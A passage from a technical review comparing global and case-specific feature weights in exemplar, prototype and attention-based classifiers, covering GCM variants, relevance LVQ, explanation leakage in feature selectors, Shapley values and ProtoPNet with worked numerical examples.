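The comparison is also not entirely even. Aha and Goldstone set the parameters through informal manual searches, with c at 10, learning rates of 0.01 for the shared weights and 0.1 for the exemplar-specific weights, and a blending exponent of 0.5. They did not penalise GCM-ISW for having two more parameters than GCM-SW, and their count of six parameters for GCM-ISW leaves out the 24 exemplar weights it learns during training. They argue that other settings would not have helped the simpler models, which cannot stretch one part of the space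 without stretching the rest. The conflict between W and Z supports this argument for the critical items.

The experiments are therefore good evidence against a single global set of weights, but they do not show that people store a set with every exemplar. Two sets of weights, one for small squares and one for large, would explain the same answers. A rule would too, and 15 of the 20 students in Experiment 1 described one. They said they first judged whether the square was big or small, then checked the line if it was big or looked more carefully at the size if it was small.

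### Weights for each region

Nosofsky and Hu tested the simpler possibility that each region of the space has its own set of weights. In their main conditions, line position separated the categories among red rectangles, and height separated them among blue ones. Of their 180 students, 60 learned four categories, two entirely red and two entirely blue. Another 62 learned two categories, each combining a red category with a blue one. Both groups trained on the same 14 rectangles and could use the same features to classify them. Nosofsky and Hu expected the four-category version to be easier because each category would need only one set of weights. The other 58 students learned comparison tasks in which the same two features mattered throughout.

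After up to ten rounds of training, the students classified all 32 possible rectangles. Two were critical tests because each closely resembled a training rectangle from one category but matched a different category on the feature that mattered for its colour. The table gives the percentage of answers from the better-performing half of each group that were consistent with attending to the right features.

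| | Four categories | Two categories | Same features throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rectangles | 94.3% | 88.3% | 98.0% |
| Critical rectangles | 70.6% | 33.5% | 93.8% |
| Other new rectangles | 90.3% | 78.6% | 98.5% |

The difference on the critical rectangles is large, even though guessing would have favoured the two-category group. But the result holds only for the better performers. Among the lower half of students, the four-category group did slightly worse than the two-category group, and many were at or near chance. Even the better four-category students did worse than students who could attend to the same features throughout.

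Nosofsky and Hu then fitted three versions of the GCM to the better performers' pooled answers. In the region-specific version, the weights on line position and height depended on the colour of the rectangle being classified, which added one free parameter. A third version kept global weights but allowed a general preference for some responses. They compared the versions by BIC, a score that penalises free parameters and is lower for better models.

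| Condition | Region-specific | Global | Global with response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories | 2141.0 | 2530.2 | 2435.0 |
| Two categories | 2517.9 | 2557.6 | 2546.2 |

In the four-category condition, the weight on line position was 0.47 for red rectangles and 0.18 for blue ones, while the weight on height was 0.14 for red and 0.43 for blue. The difference was smaller in the two-category condition, where line position had a weight of 0.64 for red and 0.44 for blue, and height 0.30 for red and 0.50 for blue. By another measure, the sum of squared errors, the global model fitted the two-category condition slightly better. When Nosofsky and Hu grouped students by their answers, only a few in that condition had answered as region-specific attention would predict. The pooled weights probably mix those few with a majority who did something else. In the comparison tasks, the extra parameter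 brought no benefit and the global model had the lower BIC.

This model has far fewer parameters than GCM-ISW, but Nosofsky and Hu had to decide in advance that colour defined the regions. They acknowledge that the field has no rigorous definition of a region, and that the distinction between region-specific and stimulus-specific attention may not be clear-cut. They also fitted the weights rather than modelling how students learned them. They accept that models based on logical rules could probably explain the data just as well.

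The results also depend on whether weights belong to the case or to the exemplars. Suppose that, in the eight-item structure, A items have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, B items have 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and c is 6. For item 111, A1 gets 0.907 and A2 gets 0.045 under both schemes. If the weights belong to the case, no comparison uses feature 3, and B1 and B2 get 0.024 each. If they belong to the exemplars, comparisons with B exemplars still use feature 3, so B1 gets 0.045 and B2 gets 0.002. An A exemplar's zero weight on feature 3 therefore doesn't mean that the feature has no effect when the model classifies an A item.

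For the same reason, an exemplar-specific model has no single set of weights to report for a decision. It uses a different set for each exemplar it compares with the case, and in GCM-ISW the blending changes each set again.

### Weights for each class or prototype

Local versions of relevance LVQ attach the weights to prototypes. Ghosh, Tino and Bunte (2020), in *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models*, explain that the user can give each prototype its own relevances or have all prototypes of a class share a set. In the squared distance, λ(p, k), prototype p's relevance for feature k, replaces the shared λₖ. Many versions give each prototype or class its own GMLVQ matrix instead of a list of relevances.

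Training still reduces μ, which compares the distances d⁺ and d⁻ to the nearest correct and nearest wrong prototypes, but each training case now changes two separate sets of relevances. A feature loses relevance in the correct prototype's set in proportion to 2d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)² times its squared mismatch with that prototype, and gains relevance in the wrong prototype's set in proportion to 2d⁺ / (d⁺ + d⁻)² times its squared mismatch there. With global relevances, both changes apply to the same relevance and partly cancel.

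Separate relevances also change what a feature can contribute to a decision. With one prototype per class, feature k contributes

λ(B, k) · (xₖ − bₖ)² − λ(A, k) · (xₖ − aₖ)²

in favour of A. The xₖ² terms no longer cancel as they do with global relevances, so the boundaries between classes become piecewise quadratic instead of linear, as Schneider, Biehl and Hammer, in *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization*, note.

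When each prototype has its own relevances, a feature can affect the decision even if the case mismatches both prototypes equally on it. For example, if the case differs from both prototypes by 2 on a feature whose relevance is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, the feature contributes 0.6 × 2² − 0.2 × 2² = 1.6 in favour of A. With any global relevance, it would contribute nothing. The feature favours A because its relevance is lower for A, so the same mismatch adds less to A's distance. A's relevances alone therefore don't show which features make the classifier choose A.

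Class-specific relevances are enough for the eight-item structure and for Nosofsky and Hu's four-category condition, where all the members of a category depend on the same features. In the two-category condition, line position separates the red members of category A from those of B, but height separates the blue members, so one set of relevances per category is too few. An LVQ classifier would need at least two prototypes for each category, each with its own relevances.

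The number of parameters can grow quickly with the number of measurements and classes. One of Ghosh and colleagues' data sets has 303 people, 13 measurements and five classes, four of them grades of heart disease. A model with one relevance per measurement and class would have 65 relevances, and a model with a full 13-by-13 matrix for each class would have 845 coefficients. The smallest class has only 13 patients, but its matrix would have 169 coefficients. Schneider and colleagues derived bounds on the error for new cases, and these bounds don't depend on the number of features. They also hold for local relevances, but they don't guarantee that the relevances are unique.

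### Weights for each outcome

Dome argues for outcome-specific weights because a shared weight can fail during learning. He studies networks that predict several outcomes from features that are present or absent. Each feature has an attention weight, which the network rescales relative to the other features present and then multiplies by a connection weight for each outcome. After each prediction, the network adjusts its attention in ten steps to reduce the total squared error across all outcomes. It sets any negative value to zero.

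Adding up the errors across outcomes can reduce a feature's weight to zero even when the feature helps predict one of them. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.2. Raising the weight by 0.3 would improve the prediction of outcome 1, but lowering it by 0.2 would improve the prediction of each of three other outcomes. The total change is −0.3, so the weight falls to zero. The downward pressure increases with the number of outcomes to which the feature is irrelevant.

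Changes can also cancel each other out. If the weight should rise by 0.3 for one outcome and fall by 0.3 for another, it stays at 0.2, which suits neither. Dome avoids this by giving each outcome its own weight for each feature and updating that weight from that outcome's error alone. In the first example, the feature's weight would rise to 0.5 for outcome 1 and fall to zero for the other three.

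He lists five conditions for the collapse:

- The total error is a sum over outcomes.
- The network adjusts attention by gradient descent on that error.
- Attention weights cannot go below zero.
- For most outcomes, the error pushes the weight in the same direction, and the rest do not offset it.
- More than one outcome can be active at once.

Dome tested the argument in three simulations that used the same three stimuli, made from four features. Features 1 and 4 each appeared in one stimulus, and features 2 and 3 each appeared in two. The networks first learned their connection weights over 50 passes through the stimuli. Dome then compared shared and outcome-indexed attention over a range of step sizes up to 2.

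In the first simulation, each stimulus predicted one of three outcomes. All four shared weights fell to zero, so they no longer distinguished the features. The outcome-indexed network kept 8 of its 12 weights above zero. Only one outcome was present on each trial, but the network also had to predict the absence of the other two, and those errors counted towards the sum. Ordinary classification with more than two categories can have the same form.

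In the second simulation, each stimulus predicted one or two of five outcomes, and no two stimuli shared an outcome. The shared weights collapsed again, although some lasted longer when the steps were small. In the third, each stimulus predicted two or three outcomes, and some outcomes belonged to more than one stimulus. Different outcomes now pushed the shared weights of features 2 and 3 in opposite directions, so there was little or no net change in those weights. The outcome-indexed network could store a separate weight for each outcome.

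The collapse is a failure of learning, because a network with no attention to any feature cannot use what it has learned. The cancellation is less clearly a failure. When several outcomes share a weight, the changes each one requires must cancel at the best compromise, so a net change of zero can also mean that learning has finished. The problem is then that no single value suits every outcome, just as no global set of weights suits all eight items in the earlier example.

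Dome's evidence is also limited to three small synthetic tasks. He measured how often weights reached zero and their final values, and did not fit human data. The networks connect features directly to outcomes, so the results are only indirect evidence about ALCOVE, which learns attention from a summed error in a similar way but compares each case with stored exemplars. The argument does not apply directly to a GCM fitted to people's answers, because it has no sequence of updates and its weights always sum to one. Relevance LVQ also rescales its relevances to sum to one, and in its later form the error has one term per training case instead of one per outcome.

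A high outcome-indexed weight can mean that the feature is evidence against that outcome. In almost all of Dome's simulations, attention strengthened the connections by which a feature predicted that an outcome would be absent, and often left the other connections unchanged.

### Attention as a choice of what to look at next

A model can also vary its attention from case to case without storing any attention weights. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* (Braunlich and Love, 2021) presents Sampling Emergent Attention (SEA), a model that samples one feature at a time and determines after each whether to sample another. *As Within, so Without, as Above, so Below* (Weichart, Galdo and colleagues) also models attention that changes while a person considers a single item.

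SEA has two parts. One groups similar past items into clusters and uses the features seen so far to predict the remaining features and the category. The other calculates how much viewing each unseen feature is expected to improve the decision, minus a penalty for looking. SEA usually picks the feature with the largest expected gain, with some randomness, and chooses a category when no feature offers a gain. Braunlich and Love used the same settings in every simulation, with 100 points for a correct answer, none for a wrong one, and a penalty of 10 points for each feature viewed.

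The eight-item structure shows why it helps to plan ahead. For a model that already knows the categories, the best guess after looking at any one feature is correct half the time, which is worth 50 − 10 = 40 points. A model that plans only one step ahead therefore has no reason to prefer feature 1. But after feature 1, one more look always identifies the category, for a total of 100 − 20 = 80 points. After feature 2, half the cases need one more look and half need two, for an average of 75 points. A model that plans the whole sequence therefore starts with feature 1, then looks at feature 2 for A items or feature 3 for B items.

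When Braunlich and Love simulated this task, SEA sampled the best features on 98.6 per cent of trials and classified 93.3 per cent of items correctly after learning. A version that planned only one step ahead sampled an average of 2.33 features instead of 2 and classified 67.9 per cent of items correctly.

On average across the eight items, SEA uses feature 1 almost every time and features 2 and 3 about half the time each. Dividing these rates by their total gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which closely resemble global attention weights, but the model almost never uses all three features on the same item.

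Braunlich and Love suggest that the weights researchers get from fitting the GCM may sometimes be averages of this kind. They simulated a well-known task with nine training items and four features. The least informative feature predicts the category for only five of the nine items, and a single optimal set of weights would give it no weight. SEA sampled that feature on 17 per cent of trials, when the features already sampled made it useful. People looked at it on 60 per cent of trials, so SEA matches the order in which people favour the features better than it matches how often they look at each one.

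The features SEA samples also determine what it can learn. In a simulation with 99 random features and one that perfectly predicted the category, it sampled no more than five features per trial and still found the useful one quickly. But if the penalty for sampling is high, it may settle on a mediocre feature and never find a better one. A feature that SEA rarely samples may be uninformative, or SEA may have sampled it too few times to learn whether it is useful.

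SEA also learns more reliably than people do. In the experiment that the eight-item structure comes from, 16 of 38 participants never reached the learning criterion, and Braunlich and Love describe SEA's behaviour as somewhat idealised. Nosofsky and Hu say that nobody has shown whether SEA, or Weichart and colleagues' model, would learn four categories more easily than two when the same features are useful for both.

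## Whether case-specific weights explain decisions better than global ones

In the eight-item structure, equal global weights don't show that feature 3 is irrelevant to item 111. A model with separate weights for the A items can show this directly, with a weight of zero. But a reader can also work it out from the model with global weights by doing some arithmetic, so this is a weaker reason to prefer case-specific weights as explanations than it seems.

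### Four explanations of the same classification

The table gives four explanations of why item 111 is assigned to A1 and item 211 to B1. Three of them describe the GCM with equal weights and c = 6, which gives the correct category a probability of 0.776 for both items. The fourth uses case-specific weights and describes a different model, which gives zero weight to feature 3 for A items and to feature 2 for B items.

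| Explanation | Item 111: features 1, 2, 3 | Item 211: features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Contributions calculated from the global weights | 1.06, 1.06, 0 | 1.06, 0, 1.06 |
| Case-specific weights | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.263, 0.263, 0 | 0.263, 0, 0.263 |

Each contribution is a weight multiplied by its effect on the log-odds of the correct category against the other three combined. For item 111, the contributions add up to 2.13, but the log-odds are 1.24. As in the four-bird example, the difference of −0.89 comes from how similarity is spread among the exemplars and does not belong to any feature.

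Shapley values leave no such remainder. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and a feature's share is the average amount it adds to the output over all the orders in which the features could join:

φₖ = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out k, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when the model uses only the features in S. For item 111, let v(S) be the probability of A1, and let the model ignore missing features when it calculates distances. With no features, all eight stored items match perfectly, and two of them belong to A1, so the probability is 0.25. Feature 1 or feature 2 alone raises it to 0.440, and the two together raise it to 0.776. Adding feature 3 never changes it. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.190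 if it joins before feature 2 and 0.335 if it joins after, an average of 0.263. By symmetry, feature 2 also adds an average of 0.263, and 0.25 + 0.263 + 0.263 = 0.776.

These numbers depend on how features are removed. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one, the Shapley values for item 111 become 0.289, 0.289 and −0.051, so feature 3 wrongly seems to count against A1. Anyone reporting Shapley values should therefore say how they removed the features.

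Averaging the absolute Shapley values over all eight items gives 0.263, 0.131 and 0.131, even though the three weights are equal. If the B items are regrouped so that feature 3 separates no categories, the averages become 0.263, 0.263 and 0, and the weights are still equal. The averages summarize the model better than its weights do, but they do not show that feature 2 matters for some items and feature 3 for others.

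So a model with global weights can have a faithful explanation for every case, even though the weights alone do not provide it.

### What separate weights add and what they cost

The best argument for case-specific weights is that some models need them to get the right answers. The case-specific model in the table gives the correct category a probability of 0.907 for all eight items. At the same c, global weights can match that for the A items or for the B items, but not for both. This is a reason to use a different model. Another model's weights don't help explain a decision that a GCM with global weights has already made, even if the two models agree on it.

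Case-specific weights can also show concisely that different features matter for different cases. Nosofsky and Hu's region-specific GCM needs only two short lists of weights to show this, one for red rectangles and one for blue. With global weights, a reader would have to calculate contributions for many rectangles before noticing such a pattern.

Case-specific weights give a short explanation only when a decision involves few sets of them. In GCM-ISW, a single decision in the eight-item structure involves 27 weights for three features. Combining them into one number per feature requires working out how much each exemplar counted, a calculation that case-specific weights seemed to make unnecessary.

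Each set of weights is also estimated from less data. If two features disagree in only 3 of 200 training cases, and a model has four regions with separate weights, at least one region contains none of those 3 cases, so how it splits the weight between the two features is arbitrary.

A case-specific model also needs a way to choose its weights, and that choice may strongly affect the decision. Suppose the model uses feature 1 to choose between its two sets of weights. Changing feature 1 of item 111 turns it into item 211. If the weights stay as they were for item 111, the probability of B1 rises from 0.024 to 0.476, level with B2. If the weights change too, as they would in the working model, the probability rises to 0.907. Feature 1 has a weight of 0.5 in both sets, so the weights don't show that it also determines which set is used. A test of such a model must therefore let the weights change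 with the case.

### When the choice of features gives away the answer

In the extreme case, the choice of which feature to reveal determines the prediction by itself. Suppose every case has three features, each with a value of 1 or 2. Feature 3 determines the class, and features 1 and 2 are random. A network called a selector receives all three features and reveals one to a classifier. It reveals feature 1 when the class is A and feature 2 when the class is B. The classifier only has to learn that a visible feature 1 means A and a visible feature 2 means B. Its predictions are always right, but the explanation attributes each one to a random feature.

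Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that when a selector and a classifier are trained together, the best selector can be one that computes the class itself and passes it to the classifier through the position of the feature it reveals. This holds if the features determine the class exactly, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every feature revealed. The best selector then reveals at most one feature per case.

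They also found the problem in practice. L2X, an existing method of this type, classified handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy after revealing a single pixel of each image, although no single pixel can distinguish ten digits that well.

To detect leakage, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator on cases in which each feature is hidden at random with probability one half. Because the pattern of hidden features is unrelated to the class, the evaluator can learn only from the visible values. They then test it on the features the selector chose. On the pixels L2X selected, the evaluator's accuracy was 11.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. In the coin-toss example, its accuracy would be 50 per cent.

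The paper's method, REAL-X, trains its classifier on inputs with randomly hidden features from the start, so the classifier does not learn to infer the label from which features the selector picks. The method's accuracy on the digits was 93.8 per cent, and the evaluator still reached 86.7 per cent with the pixels REAL-X selected.

Training a new classifier on the selected features would not expose the leak, because the new classifier could learn the same code. For a small model, one can also change feature values directly and see whether the answer changes. In the coin-toss example, changing the value of the revealed feature has no effect on the answer, while changing feature 3, which never appears in the explanation, reverses it.

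In a milder version, the selector leaves out only the feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Heart imaging may be the best guide to a patient's risk of death when the troponin level is abnormal, and a chest X-ray when it is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which scan to reveal without ever revealing troponin itself. In three artificial data sets with a feature of this kind, L2X selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases and REAL-X in every case. However, up to 10.7 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1 per cent for INVASE, another existing method.

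Leakage can occur even when features are not completely hidden. Jethani and colleagues point out that a network that produces separate linear weights for each case could encode the class in those weights. The risk is smaller when the rule for choosing weights is simple and visible, as in Nosofsky and Hu's model, where colour determines the weights.

### Nearest neighbours with a mask for every case

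*ProtoGate* (Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2023) combines case-specific selection with an exemplar-like classifier, and was designed for medical data with few patients and thousands of measurements. A network reads a patient's measurements and produces a mask, with one number from 0 to 1 per measurement. ProtoGate multiplies the measurements of each patient, new or in the training set, by that patient's own mask. It then finds the few training patients nearest to the new one by Euclidean distance and predicts their majority label. During training, one penalty pushes the network to read the same few measurements for everybody, and another keeps each patient's mask small.

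Leakage can occur even though the nearest-neighbour step has no trainable parameters, because the masks affect the distances. Jiang and colleagues argue that it cannot, because a step without trainable parameters can't learn a code. In the coin-toss example, masking turns every A case into (1, 0, 0) or (2, 0, 0) and every B case into (0, 1, 0) or (0, 2, 0). Cases of the same class are then at most 1 apart, while cases of different classes are at least 1.41 apart. A fixed nearest-neighbour rule would therefore classify every case correctly from two coin tosses. A mask that revealed feature 3 would do equally well, so training would favour neither that mask nor the misleading ones.

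Testing is needed to show whether ProtoGate leaks in practice. Jiang and colleagues made three artificial data sets, each with 200 cases and 100 features, so that they knew which features were informative. The table gives an F1 score for the selected features, where 1 means a perfect selection, and then balanced accuracy.

| Method | Selects features for | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
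| ProtoGate | each case | 0.29, 58.7% | 0.29, 60.7% | 0.17, 56.2% |
| LSPIN | each case | 0.15, 59.0% | 0.19, 59.4% | 0.19, 58.1% |
| STG | all cases together | 0.27, 58.7% | 0.22, 58.3% | 0.28, 54.0% |

The ProtoGate paper treats it as a warning sign when a method ranks higher on accuracy than on feature selection. On the first data set, LSPIN ranked first of ten methods on accuracy and sixth on feature selection. ProtoGate never ranked higher on accuracy than on feature selection, but neither did STG, which uses one set of features for every case. STG's selections were also about as good as ProtoGate's on average. An F1 score of 0.29 is also too low to indicate a reliable list of the features that matter.

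ProtoGate had the best average rank for accuracy, 2.0, among 17 methods tested on seven real data sets with 62 to 197 patients and 2,000 to 5,966 measurements. Lasso, a linear method that selects one set of features for all patients, had an average rank of 5.0. The other six methods with case-specific selection had average ranks between 5.9 and 15.3, so selecting features separately for each patient was not an advantage by itself.

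Removing either penalty made ProtoGate less accurate on all seven data sets. On the "toxicity" data set, accuracy fell from 92.3 to 87.4 per cent without the penalty that encourages shared measurements, and to 70.3 per cent without the one that keeps masks small. The version without the second penalty still produces a mask for each patient, so it is not a model with global weights, and it kept an average of 2,368 measurements instead of 76. Jiang and colleagues also tried strengthening the penalty that encourages shared measurements, which made the masks more alike. At the highest value they tried, accuracy differed significantly from that of the best setting on only one of the seven data sets, although the difference over all seven together was significant (p = 0.016).

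They also trained simpler classifiers on the masked data. The normalised accuracy of a plain nearest-neighbour classifier rose from 35 to 79 per cent, and that of a support vector machine from 44 to 71 per cent. The masked data are therefore easier to classify, but these gains don't rule out leakage, because classifiers trained on masked data can exploit the positions of the zeros.

Jiang and colleagues chose not to test faithfulness by removing features. Retraining after every removal would have required thousands of training runs, and without retraining, the inputs would be unlike those the model was trained on. An evaluator trained with features hidden at random would avoid both problems, but it would be hard to train well on data from fewer than 200 patients.

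### Masks that belong to prototypes

In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) present XSEC, which they built to detect threats such as malware and phishing websites. XSEC instead gives each prototype a mask that stays the same after training, as relevances do in local relevance LVQ. It applies every mask to a new case, passes each result through a neural network, and measures how close the output is to the corresponding prototype. To explain the prediction, it takes the most similar prototypes of the predicted class, usually out of ten, and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity.

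Since the masks don't depend on the case, they can't encode its class. The explanation is still coarse, because training pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, and two features that appear in exactly the same masks get the same importance, however differently the network uses them. The explanation also leaves out the prototypes of competing classes, so it can't show why the network rejected those classes.

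Shreekumar and colleagues tested XSEC on five data sets with 38 to 135 features, using three interventions. First, they kept the features that an explanation ranked highest and randomised the rest, which should preserve the prediction. Second, they copied the top features into a case from another class, which should give that case the original prediction. Third, they randomised only the top features, which should change the prediction. XSEC did best on three of the five data sets in the first test. In the third, occlusion did best. It removes features from the input and measures how the output changes.

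XSEC did better overall than SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values. Some of the other comparisons don't separate the quality of an explanation from the behaviour of the model it explains. In a case study of network traffic, for example, XSEC ranked minimum time to live among the three most important measurements for two cases, whereas SHAP ranked it eighth and tenth. But SHAP was explaining a different model, which may have relied less on that measurement.

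XSEC always gives the same explanation for the same case, so its stability score was a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.17 to 0.77 for SHAP. Any fixed list of features, including a list of global weights, would also score 1.0, so a high stability score is not evidence of faithfulness. The scores also come from repeated explanations of one trained model, and another training run could produce different masks.

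Shreekumar and colleagues also increased the number of prototypes per class, which gave the model more sets of weights. On the network intrusion data, accuracy rose from 99.15 per cent with ten prototypes to 99.47 per cent with 30, but the explanations did considerably worse in the faithfulness tests. The researchers suggest that the data have too few features to support so many useful prototypes.

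### Attention and Shapley values in transformers

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) compared attention with Shapley values more directly, because all their explanations described the same models. The models were versions of BERT, a language model that computes new attention weights for every text. One explanation used the attention each word received from the special token BERT uses for classification. Another multiplied that attention by its gradient (how much a small change in the attention affects the output), with negative gradients set to zero. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

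| Explanation | Single sentences (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDb) | News articles (AG News) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070, 0.279 | 0.039, 0.302 | 0.020, 0.296 |
| Attention | 0.134, 0.221 | 0.133, 0.237 | 0.087, 0.208 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.227, 0.153 | 0.236, 0.208 | 0.144, 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219, 0.149 | 0.178, 0.179 | 0.163, 0.160 |

Attention alone did better than chance, but multiplying it by the gradient closed most of the gap to SHAP. The GCM contributions in the first table likewise come from multiplying each weight by its effect. In both models, the weight alone is a poor explanation, but the weight combined with its effect comes close to the Shapley value. BERT's weights were already specific to each text, so being case-specific was not enough to make them good explanations.

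The two scores somewhat favour SHAP, because they are calculated by hiding words, as SHAP's own values are. SHAP is also much slower than the gradient method, which needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. SHAP has to run the model on many partly hidden versions of each text.

Eggen and colleagues also show that calling a number a Shapley value guarantees little by itself. If the value v(S) of a set of words S is the sum of their attention weights, the Shapley formula returns those same weights, up to a constant factor. Applying the formula to the GCM in this way would give each feature a third. Shapley values describe a model's decision only if v(S) is the model's own output.

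None of these studies compared the four kinds of explanation on a GCM or on relevance LVQ. Aha and Goldstone, and Nosofsky and Hu, compared global with case-specific weights in exemplar models, but measured how well each model predicted people's answers. For exemplar models, the support for contributions and Shapley values therefore comes from the mathematics and from small examples like the eight-item structure.

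### When a Shapley explanation exaggerates

Shapley values can mislead even when calculated correctly. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that explaining one class at a time can make that class look likelier than it is. Features that support the class score high and those that oppose it score low, so a reader who sees only the top of the list misses the opposing evidence. In their hypothetical example, a patient has a 55 per cent chance of returning to hospital, and the patient's notes include the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80 per cent.

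The earlier three-feature prototype model has the same problem. Showing only feature 1 would raise the probability of A from 0.69 to 0.77, because it leaves out feature 3's evidence against A. Reporting every signed value avoids this when there are few features.

For longer lists, Jethani and colleagues propose SHAP-KL, which credits features for keeping all the class probabilities close to their values when the model has every feature. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In the eight-item structure, SHAP-KL gives item 111 values of 0.328, 0.289 and 0.039. Feature 3 is no longer zero because it affects how the remaining probability divides between B1 and B2. The earlier values of 0.263, 0.263 and 0 are also correct, but they describe a different output.

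### Which explanation suits which question

| Question | Explanation | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the model scale mismatches on each feature? | Global weights, reported as c · wₖ | Units, and correlated features |
| What favoured this category over that one? | Contributions calculated from the weights | In exemplar models, a remainder that belongs to no feature |
| How much of this probability is due to each feature? | Shapley values | How features were removed, and opposing evidence lower down the list |
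| Which features affect any of the model's outputs? | Shapley values for all the probabilities together | No indication of which category a feature favours |
| Do different kinds of case depend on different features? | Contributions or Shapley values, listed by kind of case | Averages that hide the change |
| How does a model with case-specific weights decide? | Its weights, the rule that picks them, and contributions | Leakage, and features that act only through the rule |

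For a prototype model with one prototype per category, the contributions add up exactly and take seconds to calculate, so they suit most questions about single decisions. Exact Shapley values are also practical for exemplar models with few features. Three features require eight calculations per case, and 20 require about a million, which is still practical for a handful of important decisions. With more features, the contributions are a reasonable substitute if removing the top few features from some of the cases has the effect they imply.

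The choice between global and case-specific weights should depend on how well each model classifies new cases. If they do equally well, the global model is easier to check, because every decision uses the same weights and there is no selector that could leak the answer through the weights it chooses.

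## Deep prototype networks, where the features are learned too

Pixels make poor features for comparing photographs, because moving a bird slightly to the left changes almost all of them. Deep prototype networks therefore learn features from the pixels and use those to compare cases with prototypes. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known of these networks, ProtoPNet, and trained it to distinguish 200 bird species. Its explanations pair parts of a new photograph with the parts of training photographs they are supposed to resemble.

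ProtoPNet has no attention weights in the sense used so far. Its distance measure gives every learned feature equal weight, and the features have no names. A reader can inspect only the weights on whole prototypes.

### From image to decision

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters all over an image, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds the values of 128, 256 or 512 learned features.
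2. The network compares every prototype, which is a list of values of the same length, with all 49 cells. If d is the Euclidean distance between a cell and a prototype, and ε is a small constant, their similarity is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).
3. For each prototype j, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, gⱼ.
4. A final linear layer gives each class k the score Σⱼ wₖⱼ · gⱼ, and the class with the highest score wins.

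The network has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype for its own species and 1.447 to one for Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

Training has three stages. The first trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes, with the final weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between it and every other species. The loss in this stage adds two penalties to the classification error. One pulls at least one cell of each training image towards a prototype of the right species, and the other pushes cells away from the prototypes of other species.

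The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so that every prototype has a corresponding picture. This could change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest scores are far enough apart.

The last stage adjusts only the final weights. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning like "it is this species because it does not look like that one".

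Chen and colleagues compared six convolutional networks with and without prototypes. Adding them changed accuracy on cropped bird photographs by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points.

### How much each prototype counted

A ProtoPNet explanation includes two claims, one about how much a prototype contributed to the class score and one about which part of the image it matched. The contribution is exactly wₖⱼ · gⱼ, which is one term of the score. To explain why one class scored higher than another, the weight to use is the difference between the prototype's weights for the two classes.

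*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example with two penguin species and five prototypes. The prototype labels are only there to help the reader, since prototypes in a real network have no names. The table's last column is the similarity multiplied by the difference between the weights.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for royal | Weight for emperor | Contribution to royal over emperor |
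|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal beak | 8 | 10 | 0 | +80 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 0 | 10 | −30 |
| Royal crests | 2 | 15 | 0 | +30 |
| Emperor beak | 1 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 5 | 7 | −2 |

The royal penguin scores 115 and the emperor 47, and the contributions add up to the difference of 68. The royal crests have the largest weight but contribute less than half as much as the royal beak. As in the simpler models, a weight helps explain the result only when it is considered together with the strength of its match.

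Ranking prototypes by similarity, as ProtoPNet's explanations do, puts the emperor neck patch second, even though the patch counted against the decision. Ranking by signed contribution avoids this and takes no extra work.

### Where the match was

To show which part of the image a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph, then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels with the top 5 per cent of similarity values. It crops the picture of the prototype from its training image in the same way, so the method can pick the wrong place in both the photograph and the training image.

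Enlarging the map assumes that a cell in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph. Each cell's share of the photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, but the cell draws on a much larger area, called its receptive field, because the network's many convolutional layers mix information from neighbouring positions. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives the receptive field of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as 427 by 427 pixels. This is larger than the photograph that ProtoPNet receives, so a cell in the middle of the grid can draw on every pixel.

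A box can mislead, as in an invented image of three patches in a row with brightness 1, 0 and 1. The first cell of the grid holds the average of the first and third patches. A prototype with the value 1 matches this cell perfectly and the other cells poorly, so the box goes around the first patch. With ε at 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2. Darkening the third patch to 0 lowers the cell's value to 0.5 and its similarity to 1.6. Darkening the first patch instead has the same effect, so the match depends equally on both patches, although the box shows only the first.

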